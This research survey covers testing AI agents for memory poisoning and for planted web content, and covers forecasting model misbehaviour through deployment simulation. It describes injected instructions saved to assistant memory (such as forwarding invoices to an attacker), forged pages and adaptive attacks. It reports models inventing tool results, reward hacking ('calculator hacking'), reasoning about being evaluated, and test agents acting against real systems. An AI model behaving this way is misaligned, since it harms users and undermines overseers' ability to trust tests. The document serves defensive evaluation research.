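Many assistants save notes about their users in a memory that they read in later sessions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an injected instruction could persist if the assistant copied it into this memory. Suppose an email falsely states that the user likes to forward all invoices to a certain address, a claim that is also, in effect, an instruction. An assistant without memory might forward one invoice, but an assistant with memory might save the claim as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email is no longer in its input.

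After exposure, harm in a later session requires three things:

Pr[later harm] = Pr[stored] × Pr[retrieved | stored] × Pr[used | retrieved].

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each factor for six models. The attacker controlled only an outside document, such as a news article or a code file, and could not access the memory or the later conversation. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of planted claims about the user's preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64%. They also stored 91.5% and 6.5%, respectively, of claims meant to change how an agent acts, such as where it uploads files.

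The researchers then mixed the planted memories with harmless ones and started new sessions. Half of the new requests were about the same subject as the planted memory. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The ranges below cover all six models.

| Planted memory | Measure | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| About preferences and beliefs | Retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
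| About preferences and beliefs | Used, once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| About an agent's actions | Retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| About an agent's actions | Used, once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |

In the paper's results, 60–89% is the rate at which memories were used after being retrieved, although the introduction calls it a retrieval rate. With all three stages combined, planted preferences and beliefs affected 41–74% of related sessions and at most 1% of unrelated ones. For agents' actions, the ranges were 3–66% of related sessions and 0–5% of unrelated ones. Some products, including ChatGPT, put every saved memory into the model's input, so retrieval is certain and the user's protection depends on the model disregarding the planted memory.

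Whether an attack succeeds depends on the product's design as well as the model. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer planted memories when the researchers gave it Claude's or Gemini's arrangement of documents and memory tools. The researchers also took some attacks that had worked in the simulation and tried them by hand on the public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. This suggests that the simulation was a good guide to the real products, but it doesn't show how often a new attack would succeed.

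Adapting the attack to the defence also raised success rates here, but not for every model. An optimised warning in the system prompt cut storage of planted preferences and beliefs to 6% for Kimi K2.6, but an attack revised against that warning brought it back up to 65%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, storage stayed at zero even against the revised attack. This result is better evidence of robustness than a fixed test would give, but it covers only one method of searching for attacks.

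### Why a test of one session misses it

A test that ends with the session can miss planted text that the agent has saved to memory. Suppose the agent reads an email containing a planted instruction, ignores the instruction and does what the user asked, but saves a note of what it read. The tester records a pass and clears the memory before the next question. Adding a second session with an unrelated request isn't enough, because the model then retrieves the planted memory in only 3–18% of cases. The tester has to guess which later request will bring it back.

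*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tracks planted text through a series of sessions. In the main experiment, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 3 to 35 tasks of one kind, such as banking or travel. The researchers added one malicious instruction to a tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue. They compared five memory systems, which store notes, facts or networks of linked information. They also tested whether it mattered if the instruction was plain or had been revised by another model to suit each memory system.

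| Memory system | Instruction | Obeyed in the first session | Retrieved in later tasks | Runs with harm in a later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Plain | 25% | 90% | 46% |
| A-MEM | Revised | 19% | 93% | 71% |
| Graphiti | Plain | 23% | 33% | 25% |
| Graphiti | Revised | 4% | 31% | 30% |
| Letta | Plain | 24% | 65% | 17% |
| Letta | Revised | 26% | 72% | 51% |
| Mem0 | Plain | 21% | 57% | 15% |
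| Mem0 | Revised | 10% | 72% | 40% |
| Memora | Plain | 23% | 86% | 39% |
| Memora | Revised | 25% | 93% | 67% |

Graphiti with the revised instruction is the clearest case. Testers who checked only the first session would have found a 4% failure rate and might have concluded that the revision had weakened the instruction, yet 30% of runs failed later. Part of that gap arises because each run has many later tasks in which to fail, but the later failure rate per task was still 9%, about twice the first-session rate. With the plain instructions, the agent was more likely to obey in the first session than in any given later task, so a single-session test would at least have detected the problem.

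The results also depended on what was already in memory. When Yang and colleagues mixed tasks from all four domains and started with an empty memory, Letta had the highest rate of later harm per task. When they first added about 50 harmless conversations to the memory, Letta's rate fell to zero. Memora's fell to 5% of later tasks, but because each run contained many tasks, 45% of runs still included at least one failure. Starting every run with an empty memory is easiest, but it could lead a tester to choose the wrong system for people who have used an assistant for months.

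Planted text can also spread within an agent's memory. When an agent retrieves a malicious instruction and acts on it, the system saves a record of the session, which may contain the instruction too. In A-MEM, 40% of the retrievals that contained the plain instruction included a later copy of it, compared with 63% for the revised instruction. An operator who traces the problem to the original email and deletes the note made that day would leave those copies in place.

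## Test environments built from recorded or altered web content

Testers can see how a system handles harmful content by adding it to a private web instead of waiting for it to appear on the real one. Researchers build such webs in four main ways.

The simplest test environment is a frozen collection of documents with its own search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* contains about 100,000 documents, and *RAVine* (2025) uses nearly 11 million web pages. *DeepResearchGym* searches collections that include 87 million English pages from a 2022 crawl. When an agent opens one of its links, it gets the archived page, so everything it reads dates from the crawl. The same query always returns the same results.

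Testing agents that click buttons and fill in forms requires working websites. WebArena provided several realistic ones in 2023, and the simulated accounts in AgentDojo serve a similar purpose. Newer environments resemble real sites more closely. *StressWeb* (2026) describes one of them, REAL, which uses simulated copies of real websites. These copies respond identically every time, so a tester can't mistake a random site fault for an agent's error. *WebHarbor* (2026) also builds its environments from real websites.

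When a test uses real subject matter, a model may be able to answer without searching. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), one model answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a widely used search test, without search tools when given four attempts at each question. An invented web avoids this problem. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) had GPT-5 write 15,476 linked articles on 77 websites, full of made-up names and events. They then dropped every question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four tries. *DeepStress* (2026) generates a new document for each search instead of storing pages, and the tester chooses the document's reliability features.

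The remaining method is to let the system search the real web and alter the results before they reach it.

| Test web | What stays fixed | What the tester can change | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen collection | The pages and their ranking | Add or delete pages | Anything published since, and a commercial search engine's ranking |
| Copied websites | The sites and how they respond | Pages, layout, faults | The rest of the web |
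| Invented web | Everything | Everything, including what is true | Real subjects and real reputations |
| Altered search results | The added text | Which pages carry it, and its wording | The search engine's and moderators' reactions to the text |

### How GEOSTORM alters search results

Zhang and colleagues wrote GEOSTORM for their experiments on planted forum text. They first ran every question unaltered and logged the returned pages to find the ones worth targeting. GPT-4o-mini, given 80% of the questions in a topic cluster, then wrote a passage of 80–120 words recommending an invented product. The researchers held back the remaining questions. They used a shortened version of the passage for snippets.

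During a test, each search goes through four steps:

1. The agent sends a query to Serper, a service that returns Google results, and GEOSTORM intercepts the call.
2. GEOSTORM compares the address of each result with the target page's address, or with the start of the address if the target is a whole forum.
3. If it finds a match, it adds the test text to the end of whatever the search returned for that page. If it finds none, it changes nothing.
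4. It passes the results to the agent, which carries on as usual.

This design leaves the live web unchanged. The added text appears beside the page's genuine content, as a real comment would, and has no effect unless the search returns the page naturally.

GEOSTORM adds the text only when Google returns the page, so it can estimate exposure as well as the conditional failure rate, unlike a test that inserts the text into every run. However, it measures how often Google returns the page, and the search result might not include a particular comment on that page. In the snippet experiments, GEOSTORM always adds the text to the snippet. A real search engine picks about 25 words from a thread that may run to a thousand, and would often leave out a new comment at the bottom. Zhang and colleagues call their results a lower bound with respect to placement, since they always put the text last and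 a real attacker could use fake votes to move a comment up. That is reasonable for the experiments with whole threads, but for snippets, the true exposure could well be lower than they measured.

GEOSTORM works only where a tester can place a program between the search engine and the agent. OpenAI's and Google's research products search from the companies' own servers, and outsiders see only the finished report and its citations. The companies control that connection, so they could insert the same kind of program to test a new model before releasing it. Outsiders can attach their own search tool to a company's model, as Bi and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the search engine and page handling then differ from those the model's users get.

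### How HAE-GEO builds its pages and records each stage

Bi and colleagues first sorted real cases of manipulated pages by tactic and page type. For each of 154 invented brands of sunscreen, power banks, children's shoes and other products, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote five pages at each of the three levels of apparent support. It wrote about half of the pages from scratch and made the rest by inserting the false claim into real pages, keeping their structure and style.

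Their first attempt at the most persuasive level backfired because pages that repeated words like "official", "patented" and "certified" often made agents more suspicious. The team cut back on those words, varied the phrasing, and spread the support over several pages of different kinds. A tester who had stopped at the first version might have wrongly concluded from its clumsy fakes that agents can detect elaborate ones.

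Each agent answered the same questions in four environments, one clean and three with planted pages. Every environment had its own search index and its own store of opened pages, so nothing could leak from one to another. The log labeled each page with its origin, but the agent never saw the labels. The researchers used the log to record five events separately.

| Event | What counts |
|---|---|
| Exposure | The agent sees a search result or page from the planted set that names the invented brand |
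| Adoption | Before its final answer, the agent treats the brand as a candidate or accepts a claim about it |
| Checking | The agent searches for independent evidence on the brand and opens a new page that is not planted |
| Recovery | After adopting the brand, the agent checks it and does not endorse it |
| Endorsement | The final answer presents the brand favourably |

Suppose two agents each endorse the brand in 30% of exposed runs. One never looks for independent evidence, and the other finds some but sticks with its first impression. A test that recorded only the final answers would score them the same, although their developers would need to fix different things.

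An agent counts as exposed here if a brand name appears in the title of a search result, even if the agent never opens the page. Counting only opened pages as exposure would probably give higher conditional failure rates from the same runs.

The planted pages made up about 1% of the collection, yet agents encountered them on roughly half of the questions. That encounter rate depends on the team's own search engine, which ranks pages by how well their text matches the query. Commercial search engines also use factors such as links from other sites, which would usually lower a new brand's ranking. HAE-GEO is therefore much better evidence of how agents treat planted pages than of how often they would encounter them on the live web.

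### What a controlled web makes possible

Researchers accept these differences from the live web because a private web lets them change one thing at a time. Shah and Ozgur ran each of 587 questions ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with one false article added at the top of the first results page, with all the true articles still available. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, while its average number of tool calls barely changed, from 6.45 to 6.61. Since nothing else differed, the false article must have caused the fall. On the live web, the pages or their ranking might also have changed between the two sets of runs.

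People who used the same search tool got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable. The sample was small, and the participants knew the world was synthetic, which may have made them more cautious.

Shah and Ozgur say that first place in the results gives a "controlled lower bound on vulnerability". As far as position is concerned, it seems more likely to give an upper bound, because few attackers can count on first place, and Chen and Koudas found that a model cited the same source more often when it came first than when it came last.

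Testers can also remove pages from a recorded collection, which nobody can do on the live web. *LiveBrowseComp* deliberately created a data void by removing from *BrowseComp-Plus* every document that supported a correct answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models correctly answered an average of 26.1% of the questions with no tools, but only 6.2% with a search tool that could not find the evidence. The failed searches evidently led them to abandon correct answers they would otherwise have given, a failure that a test with the evidence left in place would not have uncovered.

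The team that owns a private web can easily repeat a trial, but doing so is harder for other researchers. Bi and colleagues released only some of their real pages because many websites forbid collecting or republishing their content. Shah and Ozgur held back much of their invented web because someone could use the same process to mass-produce misinformation. Other researchers can copy the methods but would have to build their own pages.

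### How well the results carry over to the live web

Test environments built from recorded or altered web content seem more reliable for predicting which of two systems will do better than for predicting how well either will do. The most direct evidence comes from *DeepResearchGym*, which tested five systems on 1,000 questions, once with each system's usual commercial search and once with a frozen collection of web pages. A grading model scored each report on how many important points it covered.

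| System | Commercial search | Frozen collection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9 | 42.8 |
| Search-o1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| Search-R1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The order is almost the same, but OpenDeepSearch gained ten points from the change of search engine alone. Agreement on individual questions was weaker. It was weakest on whether the cited pages supported the report's claims, where the researchers found no clear relationship between the two sets of scores. This suggests that such tests may be poor at predicting failures that depend on which page a system happens to read.

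The comparison also favours the frozen collection. The questions came from Bing searches whose users had clicked on pages in that collection, and the graders took the important points from those pages. The collection was therefore certain to contain good answers, which may be why most systems scored higher. Its compilers had also filtered out spam and low-quality pages, which makes sense for measuring research skill but removes much of what a tester would want when studying planted content.

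*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a smaller check in which one model took six benchmarks twice, first with a mock search tool that returned saved, highly relevant pages, and then with a live search service. With live search, its scores were four points lower on average and up to eight points lower on individual benchmarks. The paper concludes that the benchmarks stayed in the same order by score, but the two lowest-scoring ones changed places. A test of one model also can't show whether several models would rank in the same order with live search as with saved pages.

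The size of a collection also affects scores. *BrowseComp-Plus* enlarged its collection from about 100,000 documents to 9.8 million and found that the ranking of search methods and agents stayed the same. The paper calls this a tenfold increase, but it is nearly a hundredfold, which makes the finding more impressive. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) enlarged the same collection to a million documents, and all four methods it compared lost between two and eight points. A small collection contains fewer distracting pages, so it makes agents look somewhat better than they are. Both experiments took their extra documents from a collection of educational web pages, which are less distracting than pages written to mislead.

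It is easier to enlarge a web snapshot than to keep it current. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that depend on little-known facts published in the previous 90 days. Eleven models scored 14 to 36 points lower on it than on BrowseComp, while people solved about 30% of each set. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two tests was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. The researchers conclude that rankings on older questions no longer reliably predict performance on new ones. But much of the drop in correlation comes from a single model, DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.9. Although the study compares older and newer facts rather than a frozen and a live web, it suggests that an old snapshot would overstate how well models find information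 but still rank most of them about right.

Testers can replace an outdated snapshot with a newer one. *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (Dammu, 2026) describes a benchmark that collects web pages on topics currently attracting public attention and generates questions from them. Each edition also becomes outdated as the web changes.

An invented web has no real counterpart to compare it with, so its designer chooses the mix of reliable and unreliable sites. Shah and Ozgur made 43% of their sites unreliable and the rest reliable. They left out sites of middling quality because, in pilot runs, models struggled to tell them from the others and the results were noisy. But the real web has many middling sites, and the models' difficulty with them is a reason to include them in tests.

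All of these comparisons concern ordinary performance. Apart from the small trial of planted memories on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, there is little evidence on whether attack rates in test environments match those on live systems. GEOSTORM's results probably transfer best, because it uses Google's real ranking and whatever pages are current that day. But Zhang and colleagues point out that search engines take a while to index new text and may later drop old pages.

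### Changes that the designers did not imagine

A simulated web contains only the changes its designers thought to include. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests agents on several versions of wiki, news and shopping sites, and *StressWeb* introduces controlled disturbances into purpose-built websites. Both can show whether an agent copes with foreseeable changes, but hardly any designer would have thought to include the "MechaHitler" posts.

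In some experiments, the content changes during the test. Druck and Smith added a model's own articles to the pages it searched, and Vaid's agents read one another's latest code. The systems under test wrote the new content, so the researchers did not have to script it.

Another approach is to have a program look for attacks. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one on top of *DeepResearchGym*'s frozen pages. A model forges a page for each question, and the environment adds it to the search results and ranks them again. The attacking model compares the runs in which the agent was fooled with those in which it wasn't, and rewrites its strategies for the next round. Between rounds, the agent under attack gets a description of the strategies in its system prompt. The attacker adapts only between rounds, so the content within any one run is as fixed as in an ordinary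 snapshot.

Wang and colleagues tested five models on three sets of 100 questions. The table shows how often two of the models answered questions from one set, HotpotQA, correctly and without influence from the forged page.

| Condition | GLM-5.1 | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92% | 92% |
| Round 1, agent not warned | 30% | 20% |
| Round 1, agent told the strategies | 82% | 22% |
| Round 3, attacker has adapted | 79% | 22% |
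| Round 3, agent told the new strategies | 82% | 25% |

The two models looked similar until the researchers warned them. After that, GLM-5.1 resisted most of the attacks on this set, including the later ones, while the warning hardly helped Qwen3-Max. GLM-5.1 did worse on the other two sets, with accuracy between 46% and 62% after the warnings.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent believes the forged page or if it notices a contradiction between sources and declines to answer, though declining may be the best available response for a shopping assistant. In the first round, before any warning, their adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time across all models and question sets. The published tables show that agents believed the page in 27% of runs and declined in 48%. AuthChain, an existing attack that doesn't adapt, succeeded 56% of the time, but agents believed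 its forged page in 51% of runs. The adaptive attacks had a higher overall success rate because they caused agents to decline more often, even though AuthChain produced more false answers.

Adaptation also had a smaller effect than the headline comparison suggests. When Wang and colleagues froze the attacker's initial strategies, accuracy was 22–38% across four combinations of model and question set. A round of adaptation lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points, but each set had only 100 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

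A program like this can find wordings that no designer would have thought of, as the seller in the lawn example did. But its designers still chose the type of attack (a forged page), the type of task (a factual question with a known answer), and the criteria for success. Their scoring would not detect a forged claim that an agent saved to its memory.

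## Replaying past conversations with simulated tools

Deployment simulation replays real past conversations using a new model to forecast how often that model will misbehave after release, so test designers don't have to guess what users will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) compared such forecasts with what happened after OpenAI released three successors to GPT-5.

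### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
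4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for the models that grade replies, and measures how common each kind is.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

Call the new model X, the old model Y and the part of a conversation that OpenAI keeps h. For a category of misbehaviour k, the forecast rate is

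r_k(X → Y) = Pr[X's reply to h falls in k], with h drawn from conversations with Y.

The forecast estimates r_k(X), the rate among X's replies once people are using X. In the notation of performative prediction, it is a decoupled risk, because the old model helped shape the conversations and the new one answers them. If graders find K cases in N simulated replies, the forecast is (K + ½)/(N + 1), so a category with no cases doesn't get a forecast of zero. Thirty cases in 200,000 replies would give 15.25 per 100,000.

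The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow it to train on their data. It left out business accounts, its coding agent Codex, products that other companies build on its models, and any conversation with an attached file. The data therefore lacks much of the outside content that could carry a planted instruction.

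Eleven of the 20 categories cover forbidden or sensitive content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call or claiming to be working in the background. No category covers repeating a planted claim or obeying an injected instruction. The closest is fabricated facts, but a reply counts only if the model's reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. A model that treated a fake product review as genuine and recommended the product would pass. OpenAI could add a category for such failures, but the grader would need a way to identify false pages.

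The simulation also stops after one reply. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That may hold for these 20 categories, but an instruction that an agent saves to memory can cause harm in a later session, which simulating a single reply would not show.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. They did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so the final forecasts were still blind to them. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

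One comparison was between deployment simulation and "challenging prompts", a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses this set, which covers nine of the categories, in its system cards and launch decisions. In 13 cases across the three releases, the real rate in one of these nine categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in seven (54%).

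Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they predicted no change because no model had failed any of the extremism prompts. Counting these as misses is fair, since a test that every model passes can't forecast anything. In the ten cases where both methods predicted a change, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight. The simulation's lead therefore depends on a few large changes, though these matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

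Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The table gives six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Reasoning that it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
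| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. Misstatements about tools tripled between the two models, and the simulation forecast the new rate to within 5%. Across all three releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

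Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. Any sensible forecast would have a high correlation, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

The registered test compared the simulation directly with that assumption. It scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the observed count of K cases in N replies:

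NLL = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)].

The simulation had the lower, and therefore better, score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, so the test did not support the hypothesis that it would beat the old rates (p = 0.66). Three categories largely determined the result. The simulation's success with tool results and its failure with fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking made its average worse than that of the old rates.

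The simulation gave the closer estimate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute the weak overall result partly to the many rates that stayed about the same. This is reasonable, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will stay the same, so can't tell which forecast to trust for a given category.

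The simulation's rate estimates were better than those based on the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this result as confirmation because they had corrected a mistake in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the simulation's estimates were better in eight of the nine categories.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a small deception that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developer wanted. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

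The automated audit found calculator hacking in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. It would therefore have alerted OpenAI before release, even though the older, replayed conversations came from a model that didn't do this. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about.

An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. This supports the researchers' prediction that no new kind would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming, as they did, that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

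The simulation could find a behaviour and still misforecast its rate. For GPT-5.4, it forecast that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the rate rose to 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people's conversations have changed or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. Since GPT-5.4 wrote the replies and the conversations were the right ones, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the environment, apart from chance. The errors multiply:

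r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the forecast's total error. The first factor on the right is the error from using GPT-5.2's conversations, and the second is the error from the environment. If one factor is too high and the other too low, they partly cancel.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment contributed a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulated replies went through different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

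The study describes many of the largest errors as potentially fixable engineering problems, but better engineering may not remove all of them. OpenAI gives web search as an example of a tool whose results are hard to reproduce because they constantly change. If GPT-5.4 looked up a price in March, the model may find a different one when it searches again in a replay weeks later. In the study's split, that difference counts as environment error. The study doesn't measure how much of the error came from such changes and how much from the software.

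The error from changed conversations was small, but this is reassuring only for ordinary periods. GPT-5.2's conversations were about six to fifteen weeks older than the GPT-5.4 conversations used to check the forecasts. The rate of a typical category varied more during a single model's deployment than between that model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these deployments, so users can't account for all of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

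Much older conversations still gave usable forecasts. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations, and the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time. Outside auditors could therefore get a rough forecast without OpenAI's logs. But harassment or false claims of finished work can occur in a conversation from any year, so the result is weak evidence about failures that depend on current web pages.

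### Simulating what tools return

Replaying an agent's work is much harder than replaying a chat. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one task, many of which read or change files and services outside the conversation. Suppose an employee asked an agent in March to repair a program. To replay the task exactly, a tester would have to restore the program, the servers it used and every relevant web page to their state that day, which may be impossible. The tester could connect the new model to the live systems instead, but the model might then delete real files or leak real data, the kind of harm the test is meant to predict.

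The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into the second problem while testing agents' hacking abilities. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real systems (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming.

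A tool simulator avoids both problems by supplying the result that a real tool would have returned. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the simulator was a language model, GPT-5.4. The tasks came from about 120,000 logs of OpenAI employees using Codex with GPT-5.4, and the newer GPT-5.5 took over for the final turn. A language model asked to invent tool results from nothing will often get details wrong, so the researchers gave it four aids:

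- **The original log.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, and it can adapt the result for a similar call. It can also repeat a service failure from the original task, which matters because agents often misbehave when a tool breaks. The log helps less if the new model goes about the task differently.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a copy in a sealed-off container, where it can run commands that need no network and return what actually happens.
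- **A database of past tool calls and results.** These come from other conversations and show what a given tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a service would probably have returned, but it can't change anything there.

Another model based on GPT-5.4 then judged the results. It saw the beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. If it could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated ending half the time. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four.

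Two different models wrote the endings, which gave the judge an extra clue, so 49.5% is impressive. But the judge and the simulator were the same model, and a judge may overlook mistakes it would make itself. The researchers improved the instructions for both over eight rounds with the help of agents, so the judge was not easy to fool. A stronger model or an engineer who knew the systems might still have noticed more.

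When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real logs. OpenAI describes the rates as "just about, within error bars". The simulation predicted more misbehaviour for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues do not compare that prediction with GPT-5.5's later record, so the evidence is weaker for tool simulation than for ordinary chats, where they checked predictions against real outcomes.

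### Content that nobody has written yet

The judge compared the simulator's output with what tools had returned in the past, so it could not test whether the simulator would predict content that did not yet exist. Three of the aids are records of earlier conversations or code, and read-only access shows outside services as they are on the day of the test.

In the earlier weather tool example, the owner adds an instruction to the tool's description in June. A simulator working from March's logs would return the March description, and a judge comparing it with those logs would correctly find it realistic. But the simulation would give no warning of the June change. Even with a score of 50%, a simulation could miss every change that comes after the test.

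Optimising for realism may even discourage such changes. A tool result with a hidden instruction is unusual in past logs, so a simulator that includes one more often than the logs do helps the judge recognise the simulation. A tester who wants to know how an agent handles hidden instructions has to have the simulator include them and accept a less typical result. This test measures the conditional failure rate for the instructions the tester thought of, much as the simulated accounts in AgentDojo do.

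Without such additions, the simulation estimates the overall failure rate at the exposure found in past use, so it has the same blind spot as the test in the lawn example. Its advantage over a built web is that the requests and typical results come from people's actual work.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A replayed conversation also looks less like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and test results can be misleading if this recognition changes the model's behavior. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2 both to write the replies and to assess them. A separate copy read each conversation and classified it as real or a test. Other copies checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and for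 "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade its work.

| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for secret deception or sabotage | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
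| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Three other ability tests, in mathematics, research questions and programming, had classification rates of 98.9% to 99.9%. The classifier relied mostly on obvious features such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a particular file. When it misclassified real conversations, the users were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

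The close match between real and simulated use is partly due to the design. GPT-5.2 was responding to conversations from its own deployment, so only the reply and the environment could reveal the simulation. The conversations were also ordinary chats, whereas an agent working with simulated tools has many more chances to notice an inconsistency, such as a file whose contents change between two readings.

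In a purpose-built test, a model may almost always consider whether it is being tested. In December 2026, AISI published findings from its tests of several recent models. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

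The 96% and the 5.12% measure different things. AISI counted how often Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested during a purpose-built test, while Williams and colleagues asked their classifier directly about chats that another copy had answered. A model can also consider the possibility without concluding that it is true. A fair comparison would count the same thing in Mythos 5.2's responses to replayed conversations, AISI's test and real users. If Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested just as often with real users, the 96% would be less of a problem for forecasting, because its behaviour in the test and in use could still match.

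Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower, at 43% of transcripts from automated tests, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic scored the transcripts by examining the model's internal activity, and counted one only if awareness of being tested appeared to influence a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse. Without knowing which, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of that awareness.

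The direction of the gap between tests and real use seems to vary. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

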